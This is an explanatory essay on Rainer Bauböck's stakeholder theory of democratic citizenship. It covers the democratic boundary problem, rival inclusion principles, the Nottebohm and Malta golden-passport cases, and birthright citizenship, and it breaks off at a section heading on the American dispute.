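# Stakeholder citizenship: belonging to a democracy through a stake in its future

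## The problem of deciding who belongs to a democratic people

Stakeholder citizenship is a principle in political theory for deciding who has a claim to belong to a democratic community. Rainer Bauböck set it out most fully in *Democratic inclusion* (2018), after some twenty-five years of work on migration and citizenship. It competes with several other answers to this question, which is hard even in ordinary cases.

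A woman grows up in one country and moves to another as an adult. Twelve years later she still lives, works and pays taxes there, and her child was born there and has never lived anywhere else. Her only passport is from the country she left, where her parents still live and where she may one day return. Should one of these countries count her as a member, or should both? The country she left could keep her on its electoral roll or remove her. The country where she lives could offer her citizenship, impose it on her or make her wait. The child, who has made no choices, could end up with one citizenship, both or neither.

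States settle such cases by law. A state is one kind of polity, a political community with its own institutions of government. Cities and unions of states are also polities. A polity's citizenry is all its members, including children. Its demos is the smaller group who may vote and stand for office. The woman's child can belong to a citizenry from birth but will wait many years to join the demos.

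Most people get their citizenship automatically at birth and keep it for life. Lawyers call this birthright citizenship. Under ius soli, a child becomes a citizen by being born in the territory; under ius sanguinis, by descent from a citizen. If an immigrant woman lives in a country that uses only ius sanguinis and was born in one that uses only ius soli, her child may get neither country's citizenship. Adult newcomers usually become citizens through naturalization, which normally requires an application. Since the late 1990s, many European states have also required tests of language and civic knowledge. Legislators and voters change these rules quite often. Germany introduced a conditional form of ius soli in 2000, and Irish voters ended unconditional ius soli in a 2004 constitutional referendum.

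In the Irish vote, those who already belonged to the people decided who would belong to it in future. Ivor Jennings, a British constitutional lawyer, had pointed out in 1956 that the people cannot decide until somebody decides who the people are. Political theorists now call this the democratic boundary problem. If a polity tries to solve it by holding a referendum on who should have the vote, somebody must first say who may take part in that referendum. A further referendum could settle that, but it too would need a list of voters, and so on without end. *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* (Arrhenius, 2018) sets out this regress.

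Robert Dahl, an American theorist of democracy, complained in 1970 that the great political philosophers had almost entirely neglected the question of who belongs to a democratic people. Frederick Whelan gave the problem its modern name and formulation in 1983. He argued that democracy is a method by which a group makes decisions, so it presupposes the group and cannot also produce it. He called the problem "insoluble within the framework of democratic theory". Dahl reached much the same view in 1989.

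The problem also arises in practice. Arrhenius gives the example of the Good Friday Agreement, on which Northern Ireland and the Irish Republic held separate referendums while the government in London acted for the citizens of Great Britain. An old-style Unionist would have wanted the whole United Kingdom to vote, or perhaps Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would have called either choice of electorate gerrymandering. Both could be sincere democrats, but a vote could not settle their dispute because they disagreed about who should take part.

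David Miller, in a paper that Bowman (2022) collected in *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem*, distinguishes three parts of such disputes. Constituency is who takes part in deciding, domain is where and to whom the decisions apply, and scope is which matters the body may decide. Oxford City Council, for instance, can rule on rubbish collection inside the city but has no power over health services. The woman's case concerns constituency, because nobody is proposing to move a border. In Northern Ireland the border itself was in dispute, so a theory that only tells existing states whom to enfranchise is of little use there.

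Song (2012) identifies a weak point in Whelan's pessimism in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*. The circularity is inescapable only if democracy is nothing more than a procedure. If people value the procedure for some further reason, such as the equal standing of citizens, that reason may also bear on who should be included. Most of the rival answers are attempts to find such a reason.

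### The rival answers

The all-affected principle gives a say in a decision to everyone whose interests the decision affects. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) attributes much of its appeal to its simplicity. In 1970, Dahl thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he worried about how far it extended. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in United States elections because of what American politics did to their country. In 2007, the philosopher Robert Goodin argued that actual effects cannot determine the electorate in advance, because nobody knows whom a decision will affect until they know what the decision is. The options that voters reject also matter to people. He concluded that the electorate must include everyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda would probably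 affect, and that only a global demos would meet this requirement.

Both countries would then owe the woman a vote, but they would owe one to everybody else as well. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts Goodin's reading as the only coherent one and points out that the principle can then no longer draw boundaries, which is what people wanted it for. The principle's starting point is also open to doubt. A selection committee owes job candidates fair consideration, as Miller observes in Bowman's volume, but nobody thinks the candidates should sit on the committee. A person whose interests are at stake has a claim on the deciders' attention, but it takes further argument to show that she should be one of them.

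The all-subjected principle looks narrower. In Dahl's 1989 version, the demos should include all adults subject to the association's binding collective decisions. The usual defence is that laws backed by force shape a person's whole life, and a vote gives her autonomy some protection against those who make them. On this principle, the woman has a strong claim where she lives and a much weaker one where she grew up. In 2008, Arash Abizadeh extended the principle to people whom a state stops at its borders. He argued that border control coerces them, so they have a claim to take part in making the immigration law that keeps them out. Miller replied that a state does not coerce people merely by closing one destination to them. That reply works less well for refugees, who may have no other adequate destination. Bauböck accepts that states have duties to protect such people, but not that they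 belong to the demos before they arrive.

Bauböck's more damaging objection concerns borders. Until 1962, Algeria was legally part of French territory. If subjection to a government grounds membership, he argues, Algerians had a claim to equal citizenship in France but none to independence from it. The principle starts from the existing reach of a government's power, which is sometimes itself unjust. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious difficulties with the all-subjected principle even on the most credible account of what it is to be subject to the law. They suggest treating it as a subset of the all-affected principle, which would bring back the question of where affected interests stop.

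Shared nationality seems to offer a clearer boundary. Miller is its best-known contemporary defender. Democracy requires citizens to obey laws they voted against and look for policies their opponents can accept, and they do this more readily if they feel some solidarity with one another. A common national identity is one source of that feeling. On this view, the woman's prospects depend on how far she has adopted the culture of the country where she lives, while her child, who grew up in it, should have little trouble. Bauböck objects that states engaged in nation-building have at different times invited immigrants of every origin, selected those who seemed to fit, or kept immigrants out. Whether a nation includes newcomers then depends on its history and has little to do with democratic principle. Solidarity also may not require a nation. Song argues that solidarity and political equality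 support a demos bounded by the territorial state, with no requirement of a common nationality.

The economist Joseph Schumpeter left the matter to each people. In 1942 he wrote that every *populus* must define itself, and he accepted that a society could therefore exclude people for their religion, sex or race without being undemocratic, though it may deserve disapproval. Dahl thought this absurd. By Schumpeter's test, Britain was arguably a democracy by the end of the eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote, and so is any small ruling group whose members vote fairly among themselves while they govern everyone else. Dahl's objection seems decisive against Schumpeter's view as a definition of democracy. The view works rather better as a description of how states behave, since in practice each of the woman's two countries will apply rules that its existing members made.

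### Whether democracy is the right place to start

Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, thinks the debate goes wrong before it reaches any of these principles, because the participants treat democracy as an ultimate value and ask which electorate reflects it best. She uses "democracy" to mean a family of institutions that includes universal suffrage, free and fair elections and broadly majoritarian voting. People have reason to support these institutions for the sake of other values, such as equality, self-determination, peace and respect for basic rights. In a deeply divided polity with little trust, the same institutions may damage those values. On her view, democracy is therefore one answer to the question of who should decide, so it cannot also be the standard for judging the answers.

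Valentini would instead look at the particular practice to determine who should decide. Marc should choose which charity receives his donation, because the money is his and a forced gift defeats the purpose of giving. A lecturer sets the exam for her own course because this tends to produce good exams. For hiring, a vote of all members may work best in one university department, and a small committee with outside experts in another. No single rule about affected or subjected people yields all these results, and Valentini sees no reason to expect one for politics.

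She uses her own case as a test. In 2016 she was an Italian citizen living in Britain, and could vote in neither the Brexit referendum nor the American presidential election. Her exclusion from the referendum troubled her more. Yet the American result probably affected her interests more, because she could leave Britain, and later did, whereas nobody could escape the effects of an American president's decisions. The all-affected principle therefore wrongly implies that her exclusion from the American election was more serious. She argues that subjection to law doesn't explain the difference either, because American law threatens her with punishment for theft on American soil just as British law does for theft on British soil. She gives two other reasons for the difference. Britain could feasibly have let long-term EU residents vote, while a worldwide American electorate is impracticable.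 Those residents had also moved on the understanding that EU law guaranteed their rights, and Britain was now proposing to change those terms unilaterally. She admits that this last point is open to dispute, since every member state had the right to leave.

The argument about subjection is the least convincing part of Valentini's case. Miller, replying in Bowman's volume to a similar argument by Goodin, holds that only subjection that actually shapes a person's life supports a claim to inclusion. British tax, housing and employment law shape a resident's life every day, but a law against thefts she might commit on a visit to Ohio hardly does. Valentini's main thesis can stand without this example. She and Bauböck disagree more deeply about self-government. He considers it the purpose of democracy and valuable in its own right, limited by justice but not derived from it. Valentini also includes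 self-determination in her list of values, so the two are perhaps closer than they sound, though she would weigh it against the other values case by case.

Her Brexit example also concerns a single vote, whereas the woman with twelve years' residence needs to know which polity she belongs to, a more lasting matter. Under the stakeholder principle, she belongs to a polity if her autonomy and well-being depend on its long-term self-government and flourishing. Bauböck uses this test only for membership. He uses the all-affected principle to decide whose interests a government must consider, and the all-subjected principle to decide whom its laws must protect equally.

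## What counts as a stake

Officials who handle citizenship applications cannot observe how far someone's autonomy and well-being depend on a country governing itself. The stakeholder principle therefore has to rely on facts they can check in documents such as birth certificates, tenancy agreements and school records. These facts usually accompany the dependence but are distinct from it. *Stakeholder Citizenship and Transnational Political Participation* (Bauböck 2007) lists birth in the territory, present or past residence, a citizen parent and marriage to a citizen. *Stakeholder Citizenship* (Bauböck 2008) adds having grown up in a society, and stresses that people do not choose their stake, because the basic facts of their lives determine it.

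Residence is evidence of a stake because a resident's job, home and safety depend on local institutions every day, and after some years her plans usually do too. Someone who grew up in a country went to school there and often formed her closest relationships there, and these may still matter to her after she leaves. A small child's prospects depend on where her parents have a right to live. Marriage is similar, since a couple may have to move to either partner's country. In his later work, Bauböck defined family ties more narrowly, as dependence on a citizen parent or partner who has lived in the country.

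Dependence on a government would, alone, be too broad a basis for citizenship. Bauböck once based claims to citizenship on a person's dependence on a particular government for her basic rights. He gave this up because a foreign government can also affect those rights profoundly. American foreign policy did so for Iraqis, but he did not think this gave them a right to vote in American elections.

The indicators are only proxies and sometimes misclassify people. Unconditional ius soli includes the daughter of tourists who flies home at three weeks old, but leaves out a boy who arrives at two and does all his schooling in the country. Bauböck makes this complaint about the United States, where the girl acquires a lifelong right to live, work and vote, while the boy may have to wait until he is eighteen to apply for citizenship. A second indicator, such as residence, can correct the first. When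 Bauböck wrote *Democratic inclusion*, Swedish law let parents obtain citizenship for a child by simple declaration after three years' residence.

A state could let its officials judge each applicant's real ties instead of relying on the proxies. Bauböck prefers general rules, even if they produce some errors, to giving officials wide discretion. He does not spell out his reasons, but some are easy to see. An applicant can know in advance whether she has lived somewhere for five years, and she can prove it to a court. She can do neither with a standard like "sufficiently rooted", and an official who dislikes her religion can use that standard to conceal his bias.

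Residence is probably the best single test of a stake. Iseult Honohan, an Irish political theorist who responds to Bauböck in his book, grounds membership in people's future interdependence under a common government and treats continuing residence as the best sign of it. Bauböck likes the word "interdependence" and thinks it may be a better name for the ties he has in mind. But residence can mislead in both directions. Emigrants have taken part from abroad in their nations' struggles for self-determination, and people in an annexed territory live under a government to which they may not wish to belong.

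### Feelings, property and contributions

On this account, a person's stake in a country does not depend on emotional attachment to it. One reason is that people's preferences for a citizenship adapt to what is useful to them, so someone who wants the passport has a motive to develop an attachment to the country. Bauböck also thinks that liberal states should not test sentiment, and he criticised Britain and the Netherlands for examining immigrants' civic virtues and attitudes before naturalizing them. A sense of belonging does matter to how well a polity works, but he expects it to grow out of governing together, so he does not use it to select members. A nurse who has lived in a country for fifteen years and still finds it cold and unfriendly therefore has the same claim to citizenship as a colleague who has lived there just as long and loves it.

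Bauböck says little about property, beyond endorsing the political theorist Claudio López-Guerra's remark that political rights should not be for sale. The rest of his theory supplies a fuller argument. A foreigner who owns a holiday flat can expect the government to consider her interest in local taxes and the courts to protect her title, but neither claim entitles her to citizenship. She can also sell the flat more easily than a resident can give up the life she has built there.

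Emigrants have a better argument for counting money. Many send remittances to relatives, invest at home, support cultural institutions or help democratic movements, and politicians often cite these contributions as a reason to give them the vote. Bauböck has three objections. First, the contributions are voluntary, unlike taxes or military service. "No taxation without representation" means that those who hold power over people should answer to them, and nobody exercises power over an emigrant who decides to send money to her mother. Second, contributions are very unequal. An engineer may send thousands a year and a cleaner nothing, so rewarding contributions with votes would give the engineer more votes, which would violate equal suffrage. Third, many contributors are outsiders. A foreign investor may do more for a country than most of its citizens do, yet she has no general claim to join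 unless she ties her fate to it by living there. Revolutionary France made Thomas Paine an honorary citizen, but his case was exceptional.

The point about voluntariness is the weakest of these, since a state can make the payments compulsory. The United States taxes the foreign income of its citizens abroad, and Bauböck accepts that the slogan applies to them, though he doubts that a country should tax people who live elsewhere. The point about inequality is much stronger, and it also applies inside the country, where a resident who has always been too ill to work still has a full stake. Bauböck does allow contributions one role. A legislature deciding whether to enfranchise its emigrants may consider what they have collectively done for the country, but it may not use individual contributions to decide which of them get a vote.

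### Two readings of dependence

All this assumes that the relation between a person and a polity is clear enough for indicators to track, which Miller doubts. In his response in Bauböck's book, he asks what it means for a person's autonomy and well-being to be linked to a polity's self-government. He considers two possible answers and finds neither satisfactory.

Miller and Bauböck both reject the view that people belong where their interests would be best protected. Miller considers it mainly as a view about borders. London and Paris governed Ireland and Algeria less well than local institutions might have done, but it is much less obvious that Slovaks are better off than they were in Czechoslovakia, and a theory of self-government should not depend on the answer. Bauböck applies the view to individuals. He suspects that if everyone had a claim to the citizenship under which they would fare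 best, vast numbers of people would claim Swedish citizenship, and Sweden could no longer govern itself.

The link could instead be psychological, so that people belong to the polity they identify with. Miller imagines a passionate Francophile who lives outside France and cannot move there. She follows French news, celebrates when the football team wins and is disturbed by the *Charlie Hebdo* massacre. If identification determines who belongs, she should be able to vote in French elections, and a monk whose order has withdrawn from the world should perhaps lose his vote.

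Bauböck replies that the relation is triangular, between a person, a polity and the other polities around it. A membership rule has to suit the person's circumstances and leave each polity able to govern itself alongside the rest. The would-be Swede already belongs to another country. If that country is doing badly, her well-being suffers, but this only shows that it needs to do better. She can acquire a claim on Sweden by living there, because after some years her life will also depend on how Sweden does. The Francophile has no such connection to France, however strong her feelings. The monk does have a connection to his country, because he benefits from living in a stable democracy whether or not he values it. The same is true of a rich cosmopolitan who collects passports but meets the ordinary criteria in one country.

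This rules out both readings, but it has drawbacks. "Depend" now refers to the way a life is already bound up with a polity. Someone trapped under a dictatorship therefore cannot claim a free country's citizenship just because it would transform her prospects, and has to rely on states' separate duty to protect refugees. The wording of the principle also leaves out the other polities in the triangle, even though an official cannot tell which links to count without knowing what kind of polity she works for and how it relates to others. Bauböck admits that he has to keep the principle quite general so that it can cover every kind of membership problem.

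### Nottebohm and the genuine link

Bauböck calls the relevant ties "genuine links", a term with a difficult history in international law. Friedrich Nottebohm, a German, moved to Guatemala in 1905 and built a successful business there. In October 1939, a month after war broke out in Europe, he applied for citizenship in Liechtenstein, where one of his brothers lived. Liechtenstein waived its usual requirement of three years' residence, charged him substantial fees and naturalized him within weeks. He lost his German nationality as a result and returned to Guatemala as a citizen of a neutral state. Guatemala still arrested him as an enemy alien in 1943 and handed him over to the United States, which interned him until 1946. Guatemala also took his property, and Liechtenstein brought a claim on his behalf to the International Court of Justice.

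The Court dismissed the claim in 1955, by eleven votes to three. Liechtenstein was free to decide who its own citizens were, but Guatemala did not have to recognise Liechtenstein's right to protect Nottebohm unless his new nationality reflected a real social attachment. The judges considered where a person habitually lives, where his interests are centred, his family ties, his part in public life, and the attachment he shows to a country and instils in his children. By these standards Nottebohm had a long and close connection with Guatemala and almost none with Liechtenstein.

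Lawyers have criticised the judgment ever since. The Court took its test from disputes about people with two nationalities, in which a tribunal has to decide which is stronger, but Nottebohm had only one. Once the Court disregarded it, no state could bring a claim for him, and his strongest links were with the state that had taken his property. The same test would deny diplomatic protection to millions of people who live far from the country of their passport. For this reason the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that codifies international law, left the test out of its 2006 draft articles on diplomatic protection. Robert Sloane, an American international lawyer, argued in 2009 that the judgment makes better sense as a response to an abusive wartime naturalization than as a general doctrine about nationality.

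Most of this criticism does not apply to Bauböck, because he uses the test for a different purpose. Guatemala cited Nottebohm's missing links to Liechtenstein to deny him that state's protection, whereas Bauböck uses existing links to support a person's claim against a state that excludes her. He opposes letting states withdraw citizenship merely because someone has lived abroad for a long time or acquired another passport. Unlike the Court, he does not count sentiment. On his indicators, Nottebohm's thirty-four years of residence would have given him a strong claim to Guatemalan citizenship. He would also have had a claim to remain German, but having a brother in Liechtenstein would have given him very little claim to citizenship there.

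Ayelet Shachar, a legal theorist, gave connection a larger role in her 2009 book *The Birthright Lottery*. She compares citizenship of a rich country to an inherited estate that gives its heirs advantages they did nothing to earn. She adds a third principle, jus nexi, to ius soli and ius sanguinis. It ties membership to a person's real and effective connection with a country. Long-settled immigrants would gain from this, including those without legal status, and so would children who arrived very young. People who were born in the territory but left as babies would have a much weaker case, as would distant descendants of emigrants.

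Jus nexi and the stakeholder principle would favour the same people in most cases, but they differ on birth as a basis for citizenship. Shachar treats it as a poor substitute for connection, while Bauböck keeps it as the normal way into a state and uses connection to correct birth rules that include too many people or too few. He worries that relying on connection instead could leave some children stateless. In his reply to Honohan, who would make some children's citizenship provisional until residence confirmed it, he imagines a child born in one country to citizens of another, whose family settles in a third before she has met a residence condition anywhere. Shachar could add a safeguard for such children, so the example does not refute jus nexi. But any rule that waits to see where people form connections leaves the youngest with an uncertain status in the meantime.

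### The sale of Maltese citizenship

People who buy citizenship usually have none of the ties on either theorist's list. Malta sold its citizenship to foreigners who put at least €1.31 million into the country. According to Coudron's *Not yours to sell*, buyers paid the government €600,000, bought a home worth at least €700,000 or took a five-year lease, and gave €10,000 to a Maltese charity. They also needed a period of legal residence. Because Maltese citizens are also citizens of the European Union, buyers gained the right to live in any member state. Cyprus had run a similar scheme but withdrew it under pressure from the European Commission.

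The Commission took Malta to the EU's Court of Justice, arguing that EU law requires a genuine link between a state and the people it naturalizes. The BBC's *Malta's golden passport scheme breaks EU law, top court rules* recounts that Anthony Collins, the Advocate General advising the judges, concluded in October 2024 that the Commission had failed to prove this. On 29 April 2025 the judges nevertheless ruled against Malta.

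The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against Malta's golden passport scheme without adopting the genuine-link test. The grounds listed at the head of its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2025) are Union citizenship, sincere cooperation and mutual trust between member states, and a "special relationship of solidarity and good faith" between a state and its nationals. The judges held that naturalising people in exchange for predetermined payments commercialises Union citizenship. The Court's press release, *Union citizenship* (2025), adds that nationality involves reciprocal rights and duties. This language recalls the Nottebohm judgment, which the Court did not discuss. According to eucrim's *ECJ Topples Malta's Golden Passport Scheme*, the central idea is that a sale cannot establish the necessary bond. The Court therefore required some kind of bond, but it objected to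 a way of granting citizenship and did not set minimum ties that every citizen must have.

Several member states give citizenship to distant descendants of emigrants, and a general test of links would have put their status in doubt. In the Micheletti case of 1992, the Court had told Spain to recognise the Italian nationality of a man from Argentina without asking where he had been living. By condemning only the sale of citizenship, the judges could leave these descendants' citizenship intact. The stakeholder principle supports the judges' result but would go further, because a great-grandchild who has never seen the country may have no more of a stake in it than a buyer.

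Legal scholars have argued over the reasoning more than the outcome. Tryfonidou, in *Selling (EU) Citizenship or Exercising Sovereignty*, agrees that Malta's scheme was unlawful. O'Neill (2025) finds only limited substance in what the judgment says about citizenship itself, and that seems right. The phrase "solidarity and good faith" describes a relationship but gives officials no way to identify one. An immigrant who naturalizes after ten years' residence purely for the passport may feel no solidarity, yet nobody proposes to refuse her citizenship.

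Bauböck had attacked such sales years before the judgment, arguing that a state that sells its citizenship exploits other states' willingness to recognise it and turns membership in a self-governing community into a commodity. Peter Spiro, an American law professor and one of his critics in *Democratic inclusion*, saw the campaign against investor citizenship as another attempt to prop up a declining institution.

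### Ties of different strengths

Spiro expects decline mainly because people can be "in for a little or in for a lot" in their ties to a country, while citizenship is all or nothing and all citizens are supposed to be equal. This did little harm when few people moved and states refused to accept dual nationality, because almost everyone was clearly either a member or not. Many people now have moderate ties to several countries. Spiro argues that a genuine-link test cannot sort them, because it takes so little to show some link. International law treats birth in the territory as sufficient whatever happens afterwards. States then grant citizenship broadly so as not to miss people with authentic claims, and recipients have little reason to give up a status that carries almost no burdens. The citizenry comes to include people with strong, moderate and negligible connections, and Spiro doubts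 that equality among them is still appropriate.

But the law often draws sharp lines across gradual differences. Political judgment grows slowly through adolescence, yet a state gives everyone the vote at the same age. Miller defends residence requirements for naturalization as rough indicators comparable to a voting age. People who cross the line can be equals even if some cross it by a wide margin. Giving them equal votes also avoids the need to measure the strength of their ties, which the party in power would have a strong incentive to underrate among its opponents. The comparison with age is limited, though, because someone just short of the line for citizenship may stay there for life, while a seventeen-year-old will get the vote within a year.

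Bauböck makes citizenship less all-or-nothing by attaching different rights to different ties to a political community. In his scheme, a foreign resident can vote in her city without national citizenship, and an emigrant's child can hold citizenship from birth but can't vote until she has lived in the country. This fits people's lives better than a single package of rights would, and each condition applies to everyone. Spiro could fairly answer that Bauböck has conceded part of the argument to him, since citizenship would no longer guarantee an equal vote.

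Bauböck observes that democracies already live with some inequality of this kind. A Californian's vote counts the same as a Rhode Islander's in elections to the US House of Representatives but far less in elections to the Senate, where each state has two seats. The comparison gives him limited support, because the Senate represents states as units of a federation, and he denies that emigrants form such a unit. He grants that reconciling equality with citizenship across borders is the most fundamental of Spiro's challenges and says he will answer it, but he moves on to the misuse of citizenship for private advantage and never gives the answer. On this evidence, Spiro's objection weakens the promise of equal citizenship more than it weakens the use of ties to decide who has a claim, since that requires only a defensible threshold.

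### Four applicants

Suppose four people apply for citizenship of a country that normally requires five years' residence. Nadia moved there at thirty and has driven a bus in the capital for eight years. She has no relatives in the country, finds it dull, and tells the interviewer that she wants the passport for travelling. She has a clear claim because her working life, pension and safety depend on how the country governs itself. Her motive for applying doesn't change that.

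Pieter owns a hotel on the coast that employs sixty people. He pays a good deal of local tax, visits for two weeks each summer and has offered to fund a hospital wing. He has no claim to citizenship, because his life is elsewhere and he could sell the hotel tomorrow. The government should still hear him before it changes its tourism policy, and the courts must protect his property.

Ruth was born in the capital during her father's four-month contract there, and left as a baby. She has taught herself the language and reads the country's newspapers every morning. Birth in the territory is one indicator of a stake, but in her case it is misleading, and her devotion cannot make up for the missing connection. Had the country given her citizenship at birth, Bauböck would let her keep it, because he does not want states to have the power to revoke it. Since it did not, she should have to live there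 before becoming a citizen.

The hard case is Emil, who arrived in the country at three and went to school there, but the law at the time gave immigrant children no way to become citizens. He left at nineteen to find work and has lived abroad ever since. Now thirty-five, he holds only the passport of his parents' country, which he barely knows. His mother still lives in the town where he grew up, and he would like to be able to return when she needs care. A classmate whose parents were citizens also left at nineteen but is still a citizen, and Bauböck thinks that being born and raised in a country may be enough for an emigrant to keep that status. Emil has nearly the same ties. The main difference is that the state gave him no way to become a citizen as a child, which Bauböck considers unjustifiable.

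It would be better for the state to admit Emil now than to reply that naturalization is for residents and that he may apply once he has come back and lived there for five years. As a foreigner, he has no right to come back, and the rule would let the state benefit from its own earlier mistake. The case for admitting him would be weaker if he had left at nine, and very weak if he had left at four. The principle doesn't set the age at which a childhood in a country becomes enough, so a legislature would have to choose one.

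## Why states, cities and unions need different membership rules

Katharina was born in Graz to Austrian parents and has lived in Florence for nine years. She is a citizen of Austria by birth and of the European Union because Austria belongs to it. Under the stakeholder principle, living in Florence is enough to make her a citizen of that city too. Bauböck, an Austrian who held a chair in Florence, uses his own life as a similar example. He thinks the stakeholder principle yields all three rules, because how a person's life depends on a polity varies with what the polity does and how it relates to other polities.

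He thinks these rules are so basic that a polity that changed its rule would become a different kind of polity. If Austria automatically made every resident a citizen and dropped everyone who left, it would no longer be recognizable as an independent state. If Tuscany let only people of Tuscan birth or ancestry vote and made other Italians apply for naturalization, it would be acting like a state and signalling that it wanted independence.

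### Birth as the way into a state

States have duties to their citizens that matter most when those citizens are abroad. If Italy expelled Katharina, Austria would have to take her back. If citizenship depended on residence, that duty would have ended when she moved away from Graz, before she could need it.

Birthright citizenship also leaves fewer people stateless. A registrar can easily establish where a child was born and who her parents are, and citizenship follows without an application that someone might forget or an official might refuse. Birthright also makes it harder for states to get rid of people they do not want. If citizenship depended on residence, a government could strip its critics of citizenship by driving them into exile, and other states would have to deal with them.

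Within a state, birthright citizenship limits rulers' power to shape the electorate. Most people become citizens through facts that no politician chose, so a government has fewer chances to exclude its opponents or reward its supporters with membership, and a majority has fewer chances to question whether an ethnic minority belongs. This protection can fail, as it did in 2013, when the Dominican Republic's Constitutional Court reinterpreted the country's ius soli rule retroactively to 1929. Many thousands of people of Haitian descent lost a citizenship they had held since birth. But the court had to rewrite eighty years of law to do this, whereas under a discretionary system an official could simply have refused them citizenship.

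Bauböck also expects people who see themselves as one generation in a long line to care more about later generations, for instance when they vote on the environment or welfare. This is the weakest part of the defence. He offers no evidence for it, and evidence would be hard to find because there are no independent states without birthright citizenship to use as a comparison. The benefit to children is much clearer. They have a secure status before they are old enough to apply for one, and descent gives them the same citizenship as their parents, so the family is less likely to have conflicting rights of residence. A parent's later divorce or death does not change the child's status.

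Until 1833 the Austrian monarchy automatically naturalized foreigners after ten years of residence, but it stopped when their countries of origin protested. Bauböck would still base citizenship on residence when a new state is founded, since it has no citizens by birth yet, and perhaps for stateless people who have lived in a country for a long time.

### Taking citizenship away

Lifelong citizenship offers little security if governments can cancel it. Nationality laws let them do so for many reasons, including treason, service in a foreign army, fraud in the original application, failure to give up another citizenship and long residence abroad. Bauböck and the legal scholar Vesco Paskalev argued in 2015 that only fraud is clearly a good enough reason. Even for fraud, they would set a time limit and bar the state from leaving anyone stateless.

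The last condition mattered to Janko Rottmann, an Austrian who became a German citizen and lost his Austrian citizenship as a result. Germany then withdrew his new citizenship because he had concealed a criminal investigation in Austria. The withdrawal would have left him stateless. In 2010 the EU's Court of Justice held that Germany had to take EU law into account, since he would also lose his EU citizenship, but it did not forbid the withdrawal. By Bauböck and Paskalev's standard, Germany should have let him keep his German citizenship unless Austria restored his Austrian one.

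Several EU states have moved to revoke the citizenship of people who join terrorist organizations. Bauböck asks why a state should be able to take away a citizenship it had no power to withhold. This objection is stronger for citizens by birth than for naturalized citizens, whom the state chose to admit. A better objection applies to both groups. If a terrorist has two citizenships, the first state to revoke its own leaves the other state responsible for him, even if he grew up and became radicalized in the state that revoked it.

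On Bauböck's view, Katharina should stay Austrian even if she took an Italian passport, though Austrian law would normally withdraw her citizenship.

### Is birth an arbitrary basis for citizenship?

Katharina's daughter Lena has an Austrian passport, and a girl born on the same day in Chad has a Chadian one. Neither did anything to deserve her passport, yet the two passports lead to very different prospects. In 1987 the political theorist Joseph Carens compared citizenship of a rich country to a feudal status. Shachar makes a similar complaint when she compares citizenship to an inherited estate.

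Bauböck separates two objections to birthright citizenship, that babies cannot deserve it and that some citizenships are worth far more than others. He thinks the first is irrelevant, because nobody should have to deserve citizenship. A polity that awarded it for merit could hardly treat its members as equals. He accepts the second but blames the inequality between states rather than the rule that assigns people to them. He finds some of this inequality unobjectionable, since self-governing countries will choose different taxes and public services. Where it results from some states dominating others, the victims have a claim to redress. Theorists of justice disagree about inequalities that come from natural resources or history.

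He also remarks that a person's parents and birthplace are, from her point of view, part of who she is and not accidents. This does not help much, because the same is true of her sex and skin colour.

The separation itself is sound. If every state abolished birthright citizenship and instead gave citizenship to whoever lived in its territory at eighteen, the girl in Chad would almost certainly still become Chadian, because children grow up where their parents are allowed to live. Shachar's analogy is also compatible with his reply, since a government can tax large estates without abolishing inheritance, and she proposed a similar levy on the citizenship of rich countries.

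Carens also argues that because rich states control immigration, birth determines who may enter them as well as who belongs. This argument is harder to answer. Bauböck points out that EU states combine birthright citizenship with open borders to one another, so birthright citizenship does not require closed borders. He adds that open borders would do little for the world's poorest people, who cannot afford to migrate. Both points seem right, but the girl in Chad still faces a closed border because of her birth. In his response in the book, Carens asks whether some policies look desirable now only because the arrangements around them are unjust.

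In reply, Bauböck agrees that the present state system is unjust, partly because it lets states control immigration arbitrarily and refuse fair claims to redistribution. In his ideal world, states would open their borders to each other's citizens through agreements in which each state obtains free movement for its own citizens by offering it to others. But Austrians would gain little from the right to settle in Chad, so Austria would have little reason to sign an agreement with Chad. The people with the strongest complaint against the present system would probably be the last to gain free movement.

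His reply therefore succeeds against the proposal to abolish birthright citizenship, but it does not show that the advantage is fair. A rich state that relies on birthright citizenship while keeping its borders closed and refusing to redistribute still gives its children an unearned privilege.

### Lena's two citizenships

Lena was born in Florence and is Austrian by descent. Italy relies mainly on descent, so she can claim Italian citizenship only at eighteen, and only if she has lived in Italy continuously until then. Bauböck thinks it is unjustifiable to treat a child born and raised in a country as a newcomer. Giving citizenship to everyone born in a country (unconditional ius soli) is too inclusive, because it covers even the children of passing tourists. It can also burden those children, since a country might conscript someone who has never lived there.

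Rainer Bauböck would combine citizenship by birth in the territory with citizenship by descent, and limit how many generations born abroad can inherit it. Most European states that give citizenship to immigrants' children born in the territory first require a parent to have lived there legally for some time. Children born in France to foreign parents receive citizenship at around the age of majority and can decline it.

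Bauböck disagrees with the many scholars who treat citizenship by descent as a sign of an ethnic idea of the nation and citizenship by birthplace as a sign of a civic one. Sweden relies on descent, but it naturalizes immigrants so readily that the next generation of Swedes by descent will be as diverse as the population. Many Latin American countries have strong birthplace rules (ius soli) but give naturalized citizens fewer political rights, and the United States bars them from the presidency.

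Honohan would correct the errors of both rules after birth. She agrees that children need citizenship from the start, for protection and so that they can move with their families. But because she bases membership on continuing residence, a child born in the territory would keep her citizenship only if she went on living there, and a child born abroad to citizens would keep it only if she later moved there. The tourists' baby would therefore not keep her citizenship if she left with her parents, and families would be less able to pass on a valuable passport to children who have no other connection with the country.

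Suppose Austria and Italy both adopted these rules, and Lena's parents took jobs in Toronto when she was three. She would lose her Italian citizenship because she had left Italy, and her Austrian citizenship because she had never lived in Austria. Her parents' moves from Austria to Italy and then to Canada would leave her stateless until she qualified for Canadian citizenship. Bauböck uses an example with this structure against Honohan.

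Honohan could add that no state may withdraw a child's only citizenship, and he assumes that she would want to. This would save Lena from statelessness, but if Italy withdrew its citizenship first, she would stay Austrian, and vice versa. Residence would no longer explain which country she belonged to, and each state would have a reason to act first. Lena would also have spent her first years as a citizen on probation, while her playmates' status was secure.

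It seems better to use conditions that are met before birth, as states do when they require a parent to have lived in the country for a certain time. This will exclude some children whose parents arrived shortly before the birth and then stayed. These children need an easy way to become citizens during childhood, such as the Swedish declaration.

### The American dispute over birthplace

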